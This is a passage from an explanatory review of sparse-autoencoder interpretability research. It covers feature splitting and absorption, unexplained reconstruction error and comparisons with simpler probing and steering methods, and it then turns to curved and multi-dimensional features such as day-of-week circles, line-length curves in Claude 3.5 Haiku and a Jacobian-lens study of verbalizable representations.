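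Changing the size of the dictionary is another test of stability. In a larger dictionary, feature splitting replaces some general latents with several specific ones, as happened with San Francisco in Sonnet. If latents were fixed units, the larger dictionary would keep all the old ones and only add new ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The latents can still be useful, just as a map of countries and a map of cities can both be accurate, but the choice of dictionary size partly determines what a researcher takes to be a single feature.

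### Absorption

After splitting, the resulting latents together still cover the original subject. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) named and studied the problem in *A is for Absorption*.

Suppose a model stores "is about an animal" along (1, 0) and "is about a dog" along (0, 1). Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so it produces the vector (1, 1), while a text about a cat produces (1, 0). An SAE with two latents can represent this in two ways:

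| Dictionary | Cat text | Dog text | Penalty for a dog text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal along (1, 0), dog along (0, 1) | animal = 1 | animal = 1, dog = 1 | 2λ |
| Animal along (1, 0), dog along (0.71, 0.71) | animal = 1 | dog = 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty and needs only one active latent for a dog text. A ReLU encoder can produce these activations, for example by computing the animal latent with the vector (1, −1), which gives 1 for cats and 0 for dogs.

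The animal latent in the second dictionary has exactly the right direction, but it does not activate on texts about dogs. Someone who looked at the texts that do activate it would find only animals and might never notice the gap. If dogs made up 20% of the animal texts, a monitor based on this latent would miss 20% of them. The dog latent activates on the right texts, but its direction is 45 degrees away from the model's own direction for dogs, so steering with it would also add "animal".

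A Matryoshka SAE makes it harder for the animal latent to stay inactive on texts about dogs. Its small inner dictionary might contain the animal latent but not the dog latent, and it has to reconstruct the model's activations on its own. If the animal latent were inactive on dog texts, the inner dictionary would reconstruct those activations badly. This may be one reason Matryoshka SAEs did well in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, which has many features arranged in hierarchies.

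Correlated features can also distort the recovered directions when the features form no hierarchy. If an SAE has too few latents, it can reduce its error by mixing features that often occur together into one direction. Researchers call this hedging.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a good dictionary leaves part of each activation vector unexplained. Templeton and colleagues reported that their reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. At exactly 65%, the error would typically be 59% as long as the vector, measured from the average activation, because length scales with the square root of variance ($\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$). Korznikov and colleagues' best SAEs explained 80–89%, depending on the model and layer, which leaves an error about a third to almost half as long as the vector.

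Shi and colleagues call this remainder dark matter. It could contain features too rare for the SAE to have learned, errors in the values of the features it did learn, and the noise and non-sparse structure that Gao and colleagues suspected in GPT-4.

A large remainder can be compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data in which every vector was an exact sum of directions with no noise, yet their SAEs still left about 30% of the variance unexplained, all of it because of the SAEs' mistakes. Better training could therefore reduce the remainder in a real model, but we can't tell from its size alone how much comes from such mistakes.

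A feature that none of an SAE's latents detects may still be in the reconstruction error, where later layers can use it. The latents therefore may not show everything the model represents. Steering usually leaves the error in place, so a successful steering experiment doesn't show that the error is unimportant.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs recover a model's features, they should be useful for finding and controlling those features. Three influential studies from 2025 found that simpler methods did better, as Chanin summarises them:

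- Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers based on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. The SAE classifiers did worse, including when there was little training data, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. These are the conditions in which a short list of meaningful latents ought to help most.
- Wu and colleagues found that steering with SAE latents worked less well than simply prompting the model. It also did worse than steering with differences between average activations, the simple method that Templeton and colleagues had tried.
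- Researchers at Google DeepMind obtained similar results on a detection task related to safety. They announced in March 2025 that they were giving SAE research lower priority.

The simple method had mostly failed on Sonnet, but it had used only one or two texts of each kind, so this doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' result.

Losing to these methods doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. Logistic regression trains on labels for the property it has to detect, whereas an SAE has to find the property without labels. A classifier also doesn't have to point along the feature direction to detect the property. In SynthSAEBench, where the features are linear by construction, logistic regression beat SAEs that had learned many features fairly well. Absorption alone would lower an SAE latent's score.

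People who still work on SAEs mostly argue instead that SAEs can find things nobody thought to look for, such as the latent for inner conflict in Sonnet. Shi and colleagues also note that latents have been useful for detection and editing in particular settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see the failures on artificial data as a reason to improve SAEs, because those failures can't come from a mistaken assumption about features. Google DeepMind also continued some work on SAEs, publishing a technical paper in the same year on Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of SAEs.

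These arguments are compatible with the negative results. When researchers can already name and label a property, the evidence favours logistic regression for detecting it, and prompting or simple differences for steering. An SAE is more useful for finding candidate properties, which researchers can then test by other means.

### Dictionary size is not a feature count

Headlines about SAEs tend to give the number of latents, such as 16 million for GPT-4 or 34 million for Sonnet. The experimenters chose these numbers, so the numbers don't measure how many features the models have. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the Gemma Scope collection includes an SAE with about 65,000 latents. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for the same layer have 73,728, which is the layer's 2,304 dimensions multiplied by 32, a standard ratio in the field.

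Counting only the live latents is still an unreliable way to estimate how many features a layer has. In Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with random decoder directions, only 0.5% of latents were dead. By that count, the layer would have more than 73,000 features, even though none of those directions came from the model.

Tests with known features show that counting an SAE's latents can overestimate or underestimate the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, while Tang and colleagues' had 16,000 latents for 1,000 features. In a real model, feature splitting would raise the count, and rare features that the SAE missed would lower it.

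A more careful count would include only latents that pass further checks, such as reappearing in separate training runs and changing the model's output as their descriptions predict. If 30% of the 65,000 latents in the Gemma Scope SAE reappeared, about 20,000 would remain, still more than eight times the number of dimensions. But the 30% comes from other SAEs, and latents could reappear because the training method has the same bias every time. Several latents could also be fragments of one feature, so we still wouldn't know how many features the layer stores.

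## Features that are not single directions

When a feature isn't a single direction, several latents can be fragments of it even if the SAE has made no mistakes. The formulas so far give every feature one direction $w_i$ and one strength $f_i$, which seems natural for "is in French" but less so for the day of the week. A model could store the days as seven features with a direction each, or as a single feature that spans a plane, with the angle giving the day.

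### Planes instead of lines

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature's value to be a short list of numbers. A matrix $W_i$ with one column for each number then replaces the feature direction:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i f_i$$

Engels and colleagues also need a test for whether numbers belong together, because any two ordinary features could be bundled into one list. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its list into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, treated as independent, count as two features. A set of dog breeds, only one of which is active at a time, also splits. A circle doesn't split in either way. Its coordinates aren't independent, because a point with a horizontal coordinate of 0 must have a vertical coordinate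 of 1 or −1. It also doesn't split into parts that are never active together, because no straight line contains more than two of its points. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turn the conditions into scores.

In this version of superposition, each feature occupies a small subspace, and a layer holds many more features than it has dimensions. The subspaces must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product between any unit vector in one and any unit vector in another stays within a small tolerance. Directions inside the same subspace can overlap freely. This takes up little extra room, since in 4,096 dimensions the largest dot product between unit vectors from two random planes is typically around 0.03, compared with 0.016 for two random directions. Activations are still sums of features, so this version drops only the linear representation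 hypothesis's requirement that each feature be a single direction.

### How the circles turned up

An SAE can reveal such a feature indirectly. To rebuild points on a circle with few active latents, it learns many latents with directions spread around the circle, so neighbouring latents have similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components of the rebuilt vectors.

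In GPT-2, the researchers found groups that arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open model. They picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye, but their scores also ranked the day, month and year groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

To test whether models use the circles, they asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday:

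| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do these calculations with them.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the days or months lie on a circle. They then moved the activation vector within that plane, for example from the position of "Monday" to that of another day, and set its components outside the plane to their averages over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

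The plane from the SAE worked nearly as well as the one fitted directly to layer 8 of Mistral. Moving the day within the SAE plane at that layer put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 logits on average, or odds of about 7 to 1, compared with 2.58 logits for the fitted plane. But when the researchers used the same two planes two layers earlier, the SAE plane still gave 2.32 logits and the fitted plane had almost no effect.

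These results show that the plane contains enough information to determine the answer, but not that the model calculates with angles, because seven separate points in a plane would pass the same test.

### A ring or seven points

Prieto and colleagues found that, in small networks, compressing one-dimensional features that occur together in text can also produce a circle. Seven one-dimensional features at the corners of a heptagon would look just like the circle formed by the days of the week.

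The two accounts differ about the points between the corners. If the angle is a single continuous value, some inputs should land between Monday and Tuesday, and moving the activation there should have an effect that fits a value between the two days. If there are seven separate features, no inputs should land between the corners, and moving the activation there should have no meaningful effect.

Engels and colleagues found some evidence for a continuous ring. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. But clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

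The model then completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So the model stores the time of day, but not in the gaps between the days on the ring.

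Steering in equal steps around the ring at an early layer also had uneven effects, with later activations barely changing near each day and changing quickly between days. A similar pattern appeared in Mistral and GPT-2 XL. Part of the pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, but some of it remained when the researchers excluded those names.

Most tellingly, when a sentence left Monday and Wednesday equally likely, the activations stayed near the Monday or the Wednesday direction and moved towards the centre. This is how a one-dimensional feature should behave, with its direction giving the day and its strength giving the confidence. Adding half of each feature would have produced a vector pointing at Tuesday.

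The days of the week, the best-known example of a two-dimensional feature, therefore look more like seven one-dimensional features in superposition. But this account fits the days easily because no day lies between Monday and Tuesday. The same tests on something that varies continuously, such as colour, would be more informative. Gupta and colleagues leave these tests for future work.

How a circle forms is a separate question from how the model uses it. To test how it forms, researchers could train two small language models on text with the same correct statements about which day follows which. In one model's text, they would rearrange the other mentions of days so that, for example, Monday appeared most often near Thursday instead of near Sunday and Tuesday. If that model's circle followed the new order, co-occurrence would be the cause. If it kept the calendar order, the cause would more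 likely be the calculation of which day follows which. Later layers could come to use a circle even if co-occurrence caused it, and a model can also have a circle without using it. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

### Counting characters in a line

Quantities with many ordered values give better evidence for curved features. Many texts break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that continues them has to predict where each line ends. If a line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, a space and "tin" still fit, but a space and "aluminum" don't. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the number of characters.

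Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text. For each length from 1 to 150 characters, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens at which the line had reached that length. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them.

A linear readout of the residual stream also predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a researcher who tried only that would have concluded that the count has a single direction. But if the model placed 150 values along a single direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the highest counts would need very long vectors. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. The model instead uses a curve in six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts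 distinguishable with vectors of similar length.

Packing the curve into so few dimensions causes interference. Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those for neighbouring counts and perpendicular to the rest. In the actual curve, the dot product between two vectors becomes negative as their counts get further apart, then positive again at larger distances. Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern of signs by projecting an ideal arrangement from 150 dimensions down to five.

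Haiku uses this subspace to predict line breaks. Removing it increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within it changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

The model also appears to process the curve as a whole. It stores the line width along a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. The vectors for these matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 after it. A head can therefore detect that the end of the line is near, regardless of the line's width. Several heads with different offsets combine to estimate how many characters remain. A single rotation accounts for all of these matches, which could also be described as a long list of connections between separate features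 for each count and each width.

### One curve, ten latents

Gurnee and colleagues began with a crosscoder that had 10 million latents, ten of which each cover part of the curve. One is active when the line has roughly 35 to 55 characters, another when it has roughly 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. At most counts two latents are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. Together, the ten latents reconstruct the curve well, with slight kinks.

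Nothing about the curve makes ten the right number. Suppose a feature forms a full circle of radius 1, and an SAE with an L1 penalty spaces m latents evenly around it. A point halfway between two neighbours needs both, and their values add up to

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/m)}$$

The penalty is 1.41 with four latents, 1.05 with ten and 1.0005 with a hundred. Adding latents always reduces it, but by less each time, so the number of latents on a curve depends on how many are available in the dictionary.

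This makes it even harder to count features. The character count is one quantity with 150 values, stored in six dimensions and described by ten latents. If ten latents per feature were typical, the 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would represent only 1.2 million features, but nobody knows the typical number. Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they aren't sure whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

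Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" on dictionaries. They could avoid it here because they knew which quantity to look for. For an unknown feature, the latents may be the only way to discover the curve, as they were for the character count.

### A concept with two parts

Even a concept that has a single vector may not work as a unit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) splits such vectors into a part that the model can readily put into words and a remainder. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once.

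The researchers looked for the part that can become words by measuring how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts and combined it with the output matrix. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the residual stream along that direction makes the model more likely to output the token, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it averages.

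These directions outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream only because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so their number isn't evidence of superposition. The researchers did find sparsity, with no more than about 25 of the directions meaningfully active at a time. They define the "J-space" as all the vectors that can be made by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. It isn't a subspace, because all the directions together may span the entire residual stream.

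In one experiment, researchers computed a vector for each of many concepts. They recorded the model's activation just before it answered a request to talk about the concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 token directions accounted for a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. The best 16 of 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would account for about 5%, so this result is unremarkable on its own.

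The effect on the output is what sets these directions apart. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from some category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another in its activations and checked whether the new one reached the model's five most likely outputs:

| What they swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% |
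| The part of the concept vectors inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The remainder's success fell to zero when they also held the token directions at their original values so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into the J-space.

The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, because the researchers scaled every change to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, and the remainder is nearly four times as long. The test therefore compares the parts' effects per unit of length, not their contributions at normal size. It also favours the token directions, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the model's output.

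Another experiment avoids much of that problem. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, reports that the model then named the language as French and gave the old currency as the franc, but continued the passage in Spanish. Something outside those directions must still have determined which language it wrote. The model therefore doesn't represent "is in Spanish" as one direction with one strength, or at least different parts of the network don't all read it from the same place. The character count also stays outside the J-space unless the task requires the model to report it.

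Anthropic ran all of these experiments on its own models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the same set of invited commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The core claims, as he describes them, are that models keep intermediate results in a shared working memory and that the Jacobian lens gives access to it. He doesn't list the split of 59% against 5% among them, and he suspects that some finer details may not hold in other models. For instance, in some of his Qwen prompts, swapping an intermediate step worked no better than swapping the final answer, whereas in Claude it worked significantly better in the relevant layers.

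Nanda also expects the token directions to only approximate what the model uses. For example, a model that splits numbers into digits may well have a direction for twenty-two, even though it has no single token for that number. A concept that only one part of the network reads may not need a shared direction.
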